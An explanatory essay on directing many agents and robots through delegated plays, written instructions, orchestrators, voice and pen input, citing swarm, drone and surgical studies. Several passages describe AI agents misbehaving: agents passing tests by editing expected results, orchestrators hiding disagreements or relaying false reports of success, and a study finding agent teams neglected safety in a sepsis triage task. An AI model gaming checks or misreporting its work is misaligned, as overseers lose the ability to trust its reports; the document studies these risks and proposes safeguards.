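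A play needs a set of tasks, an order for them, blanks the person must fill in, and choices the person may leave open. *Designing for Flexible Interaction Between Humans and Automation* (Miller and Parasuraman, 2007) argues that the supervisor and the subordinates must share the same model of these tasks. Otherwise the name of a play would mean different things to the person and the machine.

In Miller's scheme, a supervisor can delegate five things, which are plans, goals, actions or states to avoid, actions or states to include, and priorities. A subordinate that can't carry out one of the first four must report this. Priorities, which Miller calls policy, help when the supervisor can't foresee the situation. In one system, a military commander could assign an importance of 0.2 to ordinary requests for weather information and 0.8 to those from a particular reconnaissance task. The software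 checked each request against these rules, usually starting with the most specific, and applied the first one that matched.

Sometimes the aircraft can't carry out a play, for instance because the target is too far away for their fuel. The planner then has to report that it can't find a workable plan. If a play only partly fits the mission, the user can change its smaller tasks. The prototype didn't let users create new top-level plays, so a mission unlike any of its three plays needed another form of control.

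Supervisors can fall back on manual control. In *A Flexible Delegation-Type Interface Enhances System Performance in Human Supervision*, Parasuraman, Galster and colleagues (2005) had people supervise up to eight simulated robots in a game of capture the flag, using plays, manually set routes or both. They concluded that the flexible interface improved performance. Miller's own prototypes were proofs of concept that had not been rigorously tested with users, and he warned that delegating to a poorly matched subordinate can create more work than it saves.

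The developer could write a bug-fix play that tells an agent to reproduce the error, write a test that fails because of it, fix the code, run all the tests and report back. The developer would specify the bug and could adjust which files the agent may edit. This play would suit the tax agent. A goal with constraints works better for the search agent, because the steps for finding out why search is slow depend on what the agent discovers.

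### One commander and a hundred robots

DARPA, the US military's research agency, tested plays on a much larger scale in its OFFSET programme. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) studied two commanders at the programme's final field exercise, held at Fort Campbell in November 2021. Swarms in the exercise included up to 139 small drones, 44 wheeled robots and 100 simulated vehicles.

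The robots searched a mock town for information, dealt with hazards, and tried to find and secure a high-value target. Printed tags represented people, explosives and clues, so the robots didn't have to recognize the real things.

The commander worked in a separate room, without a view of the robots, and wore a virtual-reality headset that showed a three-dimensional model of the town. The commander used two hand controllers to move and enlarge the model, point at a building and order a tactic such as "Surveil". The commander could assign vehicles to a tactic by naming individual vehicles, naming a label that several vehicles shared, or letting the software choose suitable vehicles nearby. The commander could also start the phases of a mission plan that the team had prepared and tested in a simulator. The vehicles planned their own routes and tried to free themselves when something blocked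 them.

To measure workload, the researchers used a chest strap that recorded heart rate, breathing and posture, a microphone and a noise meter. Neural networks turned the readings into estimates of cognitive, physical, speech and auditory workload. Every five seconds, the system combined these estimates and a value for visual workload into an overall score. A score of 60 or more counted as overload. About every ten minutes, the commander also rated workload, stress and fatigue from 1 to 7.

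Over twelve shifts, 377 of 12,181 usable scores, or 3.1% (the paper gives 3.2%), reached the overload threshold. At five seconds per score, that is about 31 minutes in 17 hours. Overload occurred in eight of the twelve shifts, and the longest continuous period lasted 4 minutes and 15 seconds.

Overload was much more common when the commander had to keep the whole swarm busy. On a day with distinguished visitors watching, the team tried to launch all 91 physical vehicles at once and keep as many as possible active. In the first 35 minutes, 16% of scores reached the overload threshold, compared with 5% during the rest of the shift.

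The longest spell came during a network failure, while the commander was trying to give orders to just 30 simulated vehicles, so the size of the swarm doesn't explain it. Both commanders said that picking individual vehicles increased their workload. One once had to pick out simulated drones from among real ones, knowing that a mistake could endanger people near the launch area. One commander described being "stuck in the mud" whenever they couldn't rely on the software to choose vehicles. In Sycara and Lewis's terms, choosing by hand turned a command that took constant effort into one that took more effort as the number of vehicles grew.

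The workload scores are approximate. The commander's job relied heavily on vision, but the headset left no room for an eye tracker. The researchers instead used an average visual workload from a model of another task. The noise meter malfunctioned on every shift, so they replaced bad readings with random values based on the good ones. The neural networks came from research on supervising a single simulated aircraft. Stress also seems to have raised the estimates of physical workload. Some of these problems could hide overload, and others could exaggerate it.

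The "single human" also had help from other people, who watched for danger in the field and changed drone batteries, which lasted only 10 to 20 minutes. Someone had to walk through the launch area with a device that revived drones disabled in the game. Another team member told the commander which plans and tactics to use. Both commanders were developers of the system who had worked on the project since 2017 and used the interface for 3 to 8 hours a week.

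Adams and colleagues answer "Yes!" to the question in their title. During the visitors' shift, one commander deployed 74 different physical vehicles in the first 35 minutes. The commander deployed 103 different vehicles only after the team added 30 simulated ones. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes another team's effort at the same exercise to have one operator command more than 150 vehicles, also using mission-level objectives.

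The study provides good evidence that an expert with a support crew can direct about 100 vehicles, some of them simulated, through prepared plans and group tactics. It provides much less evidence about directing 100 agents with different jobs. Sixty drones can share one order because they are all doing much the same thing, but the developer's five agents each need different knowledge.

### Writing an instruction for software agents

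Playbook would not plan an airfield mission until the operator specified a target, but a coding agent told to "fix the tax" will start work and guess whatever the developer left out. A written template can prompt the developer for those details, as the blanks in a play did for Playbook's operator.

Robot software offers a useful model for this template. *Copiloting Autonomous Multi-Robot Missions* (Kaufmann, Trybula and colleagues, 2022) describes Copilot, an assistant for one person supervising robots in an underground exploration contest. Each Copilot task has a duration, an earliest start, a latest finish and a list of tasks it depends on. The software checks one set of conditions before the task starts and another when it ends. The supervisor must approve sending a robot into a cave. If a task fails, Copilot retries it several times and then reports the failure.

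Copilot also shows that a structured plan can create work. Setting up and deploying four robots involved about 60 tasks. The first version gave the supervisor less to remember but still required them to start most tasks and confirm that they had worked. Kaufmann and colleagues then automated more of the tasks to reduce the workload rather than just shift it.

The developer's template needs a goal, limits of authority, dependencies, a success test and stopping conditions. For the agents working on the checkout and the help pages, the instruction might be:

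> To the tax, discount and help agents: By 4 p.m., prepare a version of the shop in which customers can use discount codes and every order shows the correct sales tax. Correct totals matter more than the deadline. Subtract the discount first, then calculate tax on the whole order and round once, at the end. Work only in the test copy of the shop. You may edit code and help pages and run tests, but don't publish anything, contact customers, spend money or open customer records. Only the tax agent may edit the order-total file until its tests pass. Meanwhile, the discount agent builds the box where customers enter a code, and then takes over the file. When the discount agent has finished, the help agent explains discount codes. The work is done when all 40 sample orders have the correct total, to the cent, with and without a code. Don't change the sample orders or their expected totals. Stop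 and ask me if a sample order is still wrong after three attempts, you can't follow the rule for totals, or you need to do something this message doesn't allow. Otherwise, stop when all the totals are correct, and tell me what you changed and what you couldn't check.

Without the rule for totals, two agents could easily round tax differently. Suppose a customer buys three items at $3.33 each and the tax rate is 8.25%. Rounding the tax on each item gives 81 cents in total, but rounding only the tax on the whole purchase gives 82. Each agent could write tests that match its own method, and both sets would pass. The correct method depends on local tax law, so the developer has to look it up before writing the rule.

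The sentence about the deadline is a policy in Miller's sense. Without it, an agent running out of time would have to guess whether the developer preferred a late result or a wrong one. The success test forbids changing the expected totals because an agent could otherwise pass by editing them.

A written limit works only if the agent follows it. If the developer can't undo an action, it is safer to also remove the agent's permission to take it. For example, an agent without access to live customer records can't delete them, however it interprets its instructions.

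An instruction this long isn't worth writing for every job, and a one-line command is better for a small fix. If the instruction takes ten minutes to write and each request from an agent takes three minutes to answer, it has to prevent at least four requests to save time. But the developer can reuse it as a "play" by changing the goal, the files and the tests.

### What an orchestrator saves and hides

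The developer could also send the instruction to an orchestrator that manages the other agents. With 12 minutes of work and 3 minutes of attention per request, as before, fan-out is 4. If an orchestrator immediately answered 60% of the requests, each agent would need the developer only once every 30 minutes of work, and fan-out would rise to 10. The remaining requests would probably be harder, though, and the developer would know less about the work behind them. If each took 6 minutes, fan-out would be only 5.

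An orchestrator can also hide a disagreement. If the discount agent calculates tax on the reduced price and the tax agent uses the full price, the orchestrator might choose one method and report only that the checkout is finished. It might also pass on an agent's false report that all the tests succeeded. If five agents each write 3,200 words, a 200-word summary contains one word for every 80 they wrote. The orchestrator can also lose detail when it passes the user's instructions to the agents, for example by shortening "round once, at the end" to "fix the rounding".

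Miller (2014), in *Delegation and transparency*, argues that people who delegate to automation can't know everything it is doing and still save effort. He proposes that what the person delegated should determine what the automation reports. The developer set a rule for totals, so the orchestrator should report every departure from it. It doesn't need to report the design of the discount-code box, which the developer left to the agents.

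Teams of agents may also make different decisions from a single agent that uses the same model. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found in *AI Organizations Can Be More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* that teams could get more done while acting less in line with their safety training. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) investigated why in *Aligning AI Teams*. In their programming tests, a manager agent divided a job among eight coding agents, all running on the same Claude model. The coding agents could see a shared folder but couldn't message one another.

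One job was to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treatment cost $4,000, discharge cost $500 and a missed case was fatal. The agents had to catch at least 95% of cases while keeping the average cost to $1,000 per patient. They couldn't do both. The 100 test patients included 28 cases, so the agents had to catch at least 27, which costs an average of at least $1,445 per patient.

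Teams caught fewer cases than single agents. The gap was about 59 percentage points for Mythos Preview (the most capable model in the study), 36 for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but at most about 5 for two less capable models. In another test, the agents built a news recommender that had to balance avoiding misinformation against attracting views. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap in that test, at 3 points, while the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. How a model behaves on its own, or in a team on one task, is therefore a poor guide to how a team of its copies will handle a different task.

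Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Agents in teams were less likely to test the whole program, discover harmful results, or try to fix the harm they found. Together, these behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the gap, but they explained the results for the news recommender less well.

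Several obvious remedies were unreliable. Group chat helped only some models. Having agents review each other's work didn't consistently close the gap, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. Telling every coding agent it was personally responsible for safety didn't either.

Naming one coding agent as safety lead, with authority to change any file, worked better. The most reliable remedy combined a safety lead with a document in which the manager set out the safety requirements before dividing the work. Averaged across models, the share of cases the sepsis teams caught rose by 26 percentage points with a safety lead, 15 with the document and 32 with both. The document hardly changed how often agents tested the program, but it seems to have made their decisions more cautious.

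Even with the combination, Opus 4.6 teams still scored 8 points below a single agent on the news recommender. The study tested only Anthropic's models. Because the two goals conflicted, catching more sepsis cases meant spending more money. The results show how to make a team choose more like a single agent, but not whether that choice is right. A person who knows that two goals may conflict should decide which one comes first.

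The developer has already put correct totals ahead of the deadline, but no agent is yet responsible for the shop as a whole. The instruction therefore needs two more parts:

For example, the instructions for a shop project can make the tax agent responsible for correct totals across the whole shop. After the discount agent finishes, the tax agent must run the sample orders on the combined version and fix any errors, whichever file they are in. The orchestrator must give every agent the rule for totals and the limits, word for word, before it divides the work. In its report, it must list any disagreements between agents, each agent's reasons and what it decided.

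Srinivasan and colleagues didn't test requiring agents to report disagreements. Without that requirement, the developer might have to read both agents' sessions to learn that they had disagreed about the tax.

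## Directing agents by voice

Speech is most useful to people whose hands and eyes are busy. A surgeon operating through a robot can't reach for a mouse to bring up a scan, and a drone operator who looks down to type stops watching the map. The developer has a keyboard within reach, but could answer the records agent aloud without looking away from the help agent's new pages.

Most voice systems for drones have made people memorize a fixed list of commands, according to *End-to-End Voice Intent Recognition for Spontaneous Human-Drone Interaction with Naive Users* (2026). Language models can interpret ordinary sentences, so people no longer need to learn a list. People can also now give ambiguous commands.

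### One command, seven steps

Suppose the developer says, "Records agent, archive the old accounts, don't delete them." The command then goes through roughly seven steps, although some products combine or skip a few.

| Step | What should happen | What can go wrong | How the developer would notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition | Software turns the sound into words | It misses the word "don't" | The words on the screen are wrong |
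| Interpretation | A language model turns the words into an action with details | "Old" becomes two years without an order instead of five | The readback gives the wrong number |
| Choice of agent | The system finds the right session | The command goes to the help agent | The readback names the wrong agent, or the records agent is still waiting |
| Permission check | The system checks whether the agent may do this and whether a person must approve it | It takes a colleague's "yes" for the developer's | They may not, unless approval requires a click |
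| Readback | The system states what it is about to do | The developer agrees without listening | They probably won't until later |
| Execution | The agent archives the accounts | It stops halfway | The agent's session shows how many accounts are left |
| Spoken report | The system describes the result | It reports success when the agent has only started | The report and the session disagree |

The fifth step, the readback, is named after the aviation practice of pilots reading back instructions so that air traffic controllers can catch mistakes. A useful readback gives the system's interpretation instead of repeating the person's words. If the developer says "Archive the old accounts," repeating the phrase would sound right whichever accounts the system had selected. A readback such as "The records agent will archive 412 accounts with no order in five years and delete none" gives the developer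 something specific to correct.

Ameri, Giacomossi and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Voice Command for Multi-UAV Swarms Using Small Language Models*, wrote explicit rules for the middle steps, for one person supervising five drones. A language model turns each transcript into four items:

command = (action, target, details, confidence)

The action is one of 13, such as inspect, land or abort. The target is one drone, one of three teams or all the drones. The details might include a location. The confidence is the model's rating of its own interpretation, from 0 to 1.

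The software rejects an action that the drone can't currently perform, such as landing when it isn't flying. If confidence is very low, it asks the operator to repeat the command. If several drones could be the target, it asks which one. The operator must always confirm a critical action, such as aborting a mission. Any other command runs immediately if confidence is high enough and otherwise needs confirmation too. The language model only fills in the four items, and conventional planning software directs the drones.

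The thresholds catch a mistake only when the model gives it a low confidence score, and a model can give a wrong result a high score.

### How often spoken commands fail

Ameri and colleagues tested their system with computer-generated speech based on 14 voice samples and 11 accents, with and without background noise. To imitate a busy operator, they left the target out of 15% of commands. In clean audio, the basic system got both the action and the target right 50.6% of the time. It often failed on names, because the speech recognizer wrote "drone too" for "drone two" and "read" for "red". Prompting the language model to account for such sound-alikes raised accuracy from 50.6% to 70.5% in clean audio and from 42.5% to 62.9% in noise.

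Even then, the system was much better at identifying the action than the target. In clean audio, it got the action right 91.5% of the time but the target only 75.4%. This is worrying for anyone directing several agents, because a correct command sent to the wrong agent can do as much harm as a wrong command.

The paper's "catastrophic failure rate" measures how often the system mistakenly carried out critical commands, such as abort or land. It fell from 0.320 to 0.074 in clean audio and from 0.414 to 0.153 in noise, but the goal was zero. A real operator might have caught some of these mistakes when asked to confirm, but the tests had no operator. The tests also used artificial speech, some of which was hard for people to understand. These rates therefore don't predict how well the system would work for a trained person with a good microphone.

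The recognizer did worst on "zoom", once turning "Drone four, zoom" into "Drone person". It almost always got "altitude" right, even in noise, because the word is longer and sounds like few others. Developers should therefore choose longer, distinctive names for agents. "Tax agent" could easily become "text agent" or "task agent", so "sales-tax agent" is safer.

Accuracy also depended on who was speaking. Before the correction for sound-alikes, the system identified the action in 60.5% of commands from a male Indian voice and 70.7% from a female one, and did better with American and Canadian voices. The correction helped most where accuracy had been low.

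In *Voice-Interactive Surgical Agent for Multimodal Patient Data Control*, Park, Gu and colleagues (2025) had an orchestrator pass a surgeon's spoken commands to three agents. One displayed patient information, one moved through CT scans and one rotated a 3D model of the patient's anatomy, all on top of recorded video from a lung operation. They tested it on 240 commands:

| Measure of success | Commands | Share |
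|---|---|---|
| Every step was correct | 158 | 65.8% |
| The result was correct at the first attempt | 214 | 89.2% |
| The result was correct after up to three rejected attempts | 230 | 95.8% |

The first two rows differ because later steps repaired earlier mistakes. For instance, the recognizer often wrote "city" for "CT", and a language model told to expect medical terms corrected it. The third row includes commands that the system rejected and the speaker then repeated more clearly.

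The surgeon first has to get the system's attention by saying "davinci". The system recognized that word in 266 of 300 attempts and otherwise mistook it for words such as "David" or "dubbing". If these failures are independent of failures on the command itself, about 79% of commands would work the first time, including the wake word.

Commands that combined two actions were harder, and three of the 15 failed, including "Can you zoom in and rotate to the left?" Park and colleagues also tried 15 requests that the system couldn't handle. It rejected 12 but accepted the other three, including a question about whether the patient's vital signs were stable, which it had no data on. In those three cases, it either showed the previous information again or hid it.

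A surgeon sees such a mistake at once, because the wrong picture appears, and can repeat the command. But if the records agent deletes accounts in a session that isn't on the screen, the developer sees no sign of the mistake.

A system may interpret a command correctly and still fail to carry it out. *Say the Mission, Execute the Swarm* (2026) tested six language models on four simulated drone missions that users described in writing. The models struggled to carry out even simple missions reliably unless the software gave them live information about the drones and structured ways to act on it.

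### "Tell it to stop and use the other version"

Suppose the discount and tax agents each have a copy of the order-total file. The developer has been comparing the copies and says, "Tell it to stop and use the other version." Even if the system recognizes every word, it has to work out what three of the expressions mean.

Of the five agents "it" could refer to, only the discount agent and the tax agent fit the command. The records agent is already waiting and the help agent has finished, so neither has anything to stop, and the search agent has only one version of its work. Park and colleagues' system resolves such cases using the last three commands and the agents they went to, so it would choose the tax agent if the developer had just been talking about tax. But the developer may have opened the discount agent's copy since then, which a system that receives only sound can't detect. The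 developer could make the choice clear by pointing at the file while speaking.

A person who tells an agent to "stop" could mean pause or give up. Ameri and colleagues' system had trouble with this ambiguity in phrases like "stop what you are doing". "Suspend" makes a drone hover, while "abort" ends its mission and sends it home or makes it land. For a coding agent, pausing keeps unfinished changes, but cancelling might throw them away.

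"The other version" could be the other agent's copy, or the file as it was before either agent touched it.

Each of the three expressions could mean two things, so the command has 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible meanings. Two of these are opposites, because the tax agent could adopt the discount agent's copy or the discount agent could adopt the tax agent's. A wrong guess discards the work the developer wanted to keep.

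It would be better for the system to pause both agents immediately than to ask the developer three questions while they keep editing. Pausing loses only a little time, and the system can then ask one question that contains the most likely answer: "I've paused the discount and tax agents. Should the tax agent save its copy and continue from the discount agent's?" The developer can say yes or correct the part that is wrong. An emergency stop shouldn't have to wait for a reply, as it would if every critical command required confirmation. Here, the system pauses the agents at once and needs a "yes" only before abandoning the work.

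The developer could also avoid the problem by saying, "Sales-tax agent, pause, save your copy, and continue from the discount agent's order-total file."

Software can spare users the effort of naming an agent by choosing one for them. *One Agent Too Many* (Clarke, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2024) compared the two approaches before today's agents existed. Nineteen people from a computer science department asked questions about subjects such as weather, flights and cars. One version sent each question to four voice assistants, including Alexa and Google Assistant, and played the best answer. In the other version, participants clicked on an assistant before speaking. They judged 71% of answers correct with automatic choice and 57% when they chose for themselves. They also rated the automatic version easier to use, at 86 out of 100 compared with 56.

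The study shows that people dislike choosing between assistants they don't know. None of the participants had heard of Ford's assistant, and only one knew Houndify, a third-party assistant. The developer, by contrast, gave all five agents their jobs and knows what each one does. The study's participants also used the automatic version first, so the order may account for some of the difference.

The method also works only for questions, because it collects four answers and picks one. A system can't do the same with a command like "stop", which would take effect on every agent that received it.

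### Quick to say, slow to hear

People speak at about 150 words a minute and type at about 50, so a 15-word command takes 6 seconds to say and 18 to type. If the developer gives one such command in each 3-minute interaction, speaking it instead of typing it shortens the interaction to 2 minutes 48 seconds and raises fan-out only from 4 to 4.3.

Speaking saves more time when instructions are long. The developer's instruction to the tax, discount and help agents is about 210 words long and takes a minute and a half to say, but more than four minutes to type. Few people can speak 210 precise words without hesitating or changing their minds, though, so the developer would still have to check the text before sending it.

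Spoken output is slower to take in than text. A 200-word summary takes 80 seconds to hear at 150 words a minute, but 50 seconds to read at the average reading speed of 238 words a minute. The difference is larger in practice because a reader can skip. If the summary spends 40 words on each of the five agents and the records agent comes fourth, the developer has to listen for 48 seconds before learning that it has a question, which they could find at a glance on a screen.

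A spoken summary also leaves nothing to look back at. If the phone rings during the part about the tax agent, the developer has to ask to hear it again. And listening competes with other work. Ameri and colleagues cite an experiment in which sound feedback helped operators of remote vehicles make decisions when their workload was low, but worsened their sense of orientation when it was high. A supervisor with several urgent problems may therefore be least able to use a spoken report.

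Designers can keep spoken reports short. In a programming example, OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026) tells Codex to answer "in two short spoken sentences." Two sentences are enough to report that the records agent has a question, but they give a supervisor far too little information to judge an hour of work.

Speaking doesn't always save time, even on input. In *Voice CMS*, Wolny and Szczerbak (2025) asked seven people to update the information that a digital assistant gives hotel guests, for example to report a broken jacuzzi or a new restaurant menu. Each person did nine tasks twice, once by voice and once with an ordinary graphical form.

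| Average result | Voice | Graphical form |
|---|---|---|
| Time per task | 204 seconds | 179 seconds |
| Quality of the entry, out of 5 | 4.40 | 4.54 |
| Ease of the task, out of 7 | 5.10 | 5.86 |
| Overall usability, out of 100 | 67.5 | 78.6 |

In Wolny and Szczerbak's study, people preferred voice to the form for easy tasks, but the form became more popular for medium and complex ones. The researchers had expected the preference for voice to grow with complexity, since people could describe a complicated change in their own words. Complex tasks needed more exchanges, and tasks took about 41 seconds longer for each additional message.

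After each new piece of information, the voice system summarized what it had understood, and all participants left these summaries on. But more summaries were not associated with better entries. One participant found it "harder to catch errors like 8.20 instead of 8-20" by ear. People still missed mistakes in the summaries, which suggests that spoken summaries are a weak check on numbers.

The averages are rough because the study had only seven participants. The prototype also made recognition errors and used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a model from 2024, so a newer system might be faster. But better recognition wouldn't make 8.20 and 8-20 easier to tell apart by ear. Several participants suggested speaking the information and checking it on a screen.

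### ChatGPT Voice in Work and Codex

On 23 July 2026, OpenAI added voice to Codex and to ChatGPT Work, its agent for longer office tasks. The release notes in OpenAI's *ChatGPT Business* (2026) list four uses: starting tasks, checking progress, asking questions about agents, and coordinating several agents through one conversation. At launch, people could use voice in the desktop app for macOS and Windows or from an iPhone paired with the computer. Business customers paid about 6 credits per minute of conversation, on top of the normal price of the agents' work.

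According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Work and Codex*, people can now also talk to ChatGPT Work on the web and phones, while voice for Codex still runs through the desktop app.

With a tool like this, the developer could ask which agents need attention, learn that the records agent has a question and the help agent has finished, and answer the question without opening either session. *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT Voice so you can have ongoing conversations* (Forlini, 2026) reports OpenAI's own example of someone preparing for a work trip who asks ChatGPT to check their calendar for conflicts, search their inbox for flight changes and prepare notes for meetings while they make coffee. These tasks suit voice well because they are independent and mostly involve gathering information. The discount and tax agents would be harder to direct by voice because they disagree about one file.

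OpenAI's *Using voice* explains that a task's progress and finished files stay visible on the screen while a person works by voice. It suggests asking to see the latest version and "what still needs my input". When no conversation is necessary, it recommends dictation, which turns speech into text for the person to send.

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Voice* gives several limits that matter to a supervisor:

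- A person can have only one voice conversation at a time.
- The system works best with one speaker and may reply when people nearby are talking to each other.
- A long pause can prompt a reply, even if the person has asked it to wait.
- The transcript may not match what either side said.
- On the web and on phones, people can't approve an action by speaking. They have to use the controls on the screen.

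Because of the fourth limit, the transcript can't serve as a record of what the developer ordered. If the records agent deletes the accounts and the transcript reads "delete them", the mistake could have come from the developer, the voice model or the transcription. A record of the exact command that reached the agent would narrow this down.

The last limit is a sensible precaution because it prevents a colleague's "yes" from approving a deletion and requires the developer to look at the screen before agreeing. OpenAI states this rule for the web and phones. In the desktop app, voice uses the permissions already in force for Work or Codex.

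### What full-duplex voice adds

A full-duplex voice system can listen and speak at the same time. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026) compares this design with two earlier ones. The first version of ChatGPT Voice used three models in a row, one to transcribe speech, one to write a reply and one to read it aloud. This was slow and could lose information such as tone. The next version handled sound in a single model but waited for silence before replying, so it could mistake a pause for the end of a sentence.

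GPT-Live, the full-duplex model behind the July release, processes incoming sound continuously. It decides many times a second whether to speak, keep listening, pause, interrupt or use a tool. It passes harder work to another model and can continue the conversation while that model works.

For a supervisor, the main benefit is being able to interrupt. They can cut off a long status report with "skip to the records agent", or say "no, the other one" as soon as the system reads back the wrong agent's name. This partly makes up for how slow spoken output is.

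If the developer says "stop" while the system is describing the tax agent's work, they might want to stop the agent or only the description. Interrupting the voice doesn't necessarily interrupt an agent working in the background, so the system should say or show which one has stopped.

GPT-Live says things like "mhmm" and "got it" to show that it is following. This helps in ordinary conversation, but a developer might take "got it" to mean that an agent has accepted a command. A system that directs agents should make its confirmations clearly different from these acknowledgements.

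In OpenAI's tests, GPT-Live-1 handled conversation better than the company's previous real-time model, scoring 30 percentage points higher on Full Duplex Bench, which tests pauses, turn-taking and interruptions. The language-learning company Speak found that GPT-Live-1 interrupted learners almost 80% less often than turn-based systems did. OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) covers safety in conversation, including self-harm and emotional reliance. Willison (2026), an independent developer with early access, called the model "very impressive", but he had used it in the iPhone app, before the desktop release.

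None of these results shows how often a spoken command reaches the wrong agent, or how often the voice system reports unfinished work as done. Someone choosing a system for five agents needs those two figures most.

### When to speak and when to look

The right kind of confirmation depends on how much harm a mistake would do and whether the person would notice it in time. Ameri and colleagues warn that constant requests for confirmation would make their system unusable, and people who say "yes" 50 times a day will probably stop listening to the question.

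| Kind of command | Example | Suitable confirmation |
|---|---|---|
| A question | "Which agents are waiting for me?" | None, because a wrong answer does little harm |
| Something easy to undo | "Pause the sales-tax agent." | Do it at once, then name the agent that has paused |
| A change of direction | "Sales-tax agent, round once per order." | A spoken readback with the agent and the action |
| Exact numbers, dates or names | "Archive accounts with no order since 5 December 2021." | The text on the screen before work starts |
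| A long instruction | The 210-word message to three agents | Dictate it, correct it on the screen, then send it |
| Something hard to undo | "Delete the old accounts." | A click next to a description of what will disappear |

If a command fits more than one row, the developer should use the strictest confirmation. Archiving the accounts is easy to undo if the shop keeps them, but a wrong date could still lock out hundreds of customers before anyone noticed.

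The table applies to a quiet room with one speaker. In a shared office, the developer should mute the microphone between commands, and even a change of direction should appear on the screen before the agent acts on it.

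## Directing agents by pen, touch and combined input

Pointing would resolve most of the ambiguity in "Tell it to stop and use the other version." If the developer touched the tax agent's card while saying "it" and the discount agent's copy of the file while saying "the other version", the command would have two possible meanings instead of eight. The system would only have to find out whether "stop" meant pause or give up.

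A tap marks a place, an outline shows the extent of an area, a line traces a path, and a loop gathers several things into a group. A person can also touch something to refer to it without knowing its name. Words work better for actions, reasons, conditions and anything that isn't on the screen; for example, "pause every agent that hasn't run its tests" would be hard to draw.

### From "Put that there" to QuickSet

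*Put-That-There* (Bolt, 1980) described an MIT system that combined speech with pointing. The user sat about eight feet from a wall-sized screen, wore a magnetic sensor on one wrist, and moved coloured shapes around the screen. The speech recognizer had a vocabulary of up to 120 words and accepted at most five words per sentence. The user could point and say "Put that there" instead of "Move the blue triangle to the right of the green square."

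The system read the position of the user's hand when the user said "that" and again at "there". It waited if the place was missing, so a user could say "Create a blue square", take a while to choose a spot, and then say "there". A shape's colour faded as soon as the user addressed it, so the user could see which shape the system had picked. In *Put-that-there*, Bolt, Schmandt and Hulteen assumed that speech recognition would never be fully accurate, and their system asked the user aloud about ambiguous input. Bolt's paper demonstrated the idea but didn't measure how well people could use it.

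*QuickSet* (Cohen, Johnston and colleagues, 1997) gave the pen a larger role. Users set up military training simulations on a map, using a handheld computer. They could draw a line and say "barbed wire", or trace a path and tell a platoon to follow it. Creating a boundary called "phase line green" by speech alone took 23 words, because the user had to read out two six-digit positions. With a pen, the user drew the line and said its three-word name. At 150 words a minute, that cuts the speaking time from about nine seconds to just over one.

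QuickSet's users could also do any task with only the pen or only speech. When the US Army's 82nd Airborne used it in a tent among generators, explosions and low-flying jets, speech didn't work, but they could still use the pen.

### How the system joins words and marks

Johnston, in *Unification-based Multimodal Parsing*, explains how QuickSet combines the two inputs:

1. **Recognize each input separately.** The speech and pen recognizers each list several possible interpretations, with a probability for each.
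2. **Find the blanks.** "Helicopter" means "create a helicopter at a point", and the point is missing.
3. **Match by meaning.** A dot can fill that blank, but a line can't.
4. **Match by time.** The speech must overlap the pen mark or start within four seconds of it.
5. **Score the combination.** The system multiplies the two probabilities. In Johnston's example, 0.85 for "helicopter" and 0.69 for the dot give 0.59.
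6. **Act on the best match.** The system carries out the most probable complete command and discards any others that use the same words or marks.

Some commands need two marks. For "Sandbag wall from here to here," the user must draw two points, one after the other. An input expires if the system finds no matching input to combine it with.

Matching by meaning also lets the system use each input to correct recognition errors in the other. Suppose the developer circles the tax agent's card and says "pause this". The speech recognizer gives "paste this" a probability of 0.5 and "pause this" only 0.4. The pen recognizer gives a probability of 0.8 that the circle surrounds an agent and 0.1 that it surrounds a text field. Pausing needs an agent and pasting needs a text field, so the system scores pausing at 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 and pasting at 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05, and correctly chooses to pause the agent.

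*Taming Recognition Errors with a Multimodal Interface* gives a real example from QuickSet. A user said "zoom out" and drew a tick. The speech recognizer ranked "zoom out" fourth, but the three phrases above it made sense only with a circle or a question mark, so the system rejected them.

The same article reports two experiments in which each person gave QuickSet 100 commands. In the first, with eight native English speakers and eight people with other first languages, combining the inputs cut the error rate for speech by 41%. It corrected 15% of commands from speakers with accents and 8.5% of those from native speakers. Speech recognition alone was less accurate for people with accents, but the two groups did not differ significantly when using the combined system. In the second experiment, 22 people gave commands both in a quiet room and while walking through a cafeteria. Combining the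 inputs cut errors by 19% with a noise-cancelling microphone and 35% with a built-in one.

These recognizers date from around the 1990s, and newer ones make fewer mistakes that need correcting with a pen. But pointing still identifies the target, which is the hardest part of a command for speech systems to recognize. Ameri and colleagues' system misidentified the target much more often than the action, and an operator could have avoided those mistakes by touching the right drone.

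Matching speech to touch by time is harder with software agents because their cards can move on the screen. If a list puts agents with questions at the top, a card can move just as the developer reaches for it. The system should therefore record which agent was under the finger at the moment of contact, and match that touch to the time the developer spoke, even if the transcript arrives a second later. It should also highlight the chosen card, much as Bolt's system faded a shape, so that the developer can catch a mistake.

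### Moving robots with fingers and sketches

*Multi-Touch Interaction for Robot Command and Control* (Micire, 2010) examined which gestures people expect to work. Micire showed 31 people pictures of robots on a touch-sensitive table, and they made up gestures for 26 tasks, such as sending two robots to different places or turning a team to face a target. He recorded 3,197 gestures, but the pictures never reacted, so the study did not test how well an interface would perform.

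With one or two robots, most people skipped selection and dragged a robot to its destination. With three or more, they selected the group first, often by drawing a loop around it. They averaged 2.75 group selections and 0.43 individual selections in those tasks. An interface that supports only one of these methods would therefore feel wrong for some team sizes. When people had to name a robot or a team, 87% expected to write the name by hand, and 13% described an on-screen keyboard.

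*Touch and Toys* (Guo, Young and Sharlin, 2009) measured how well 23 people could arrange one, two or three real robots to match a picture, either by dragging icons on a table or by moving toys that stood for the robots.

| Robots | Average time by touch | Average time with toys |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 138 seconds | 141 seconds |
| 2 | 188 seconds | 170 seconds |
| 3 | 265 seconds | 256 seconds |

Moving three robots took less than twice as long as moving one, probably because people could start one while another was still moving. The toys were significantly faster than touch only with two robots, but people liked them better with both two and three. With three robots, 83% found the formations easy to make with toys, compared with 57% by touch. The toys were about the size of the robots, so nobody could put two in the same place by mistake.

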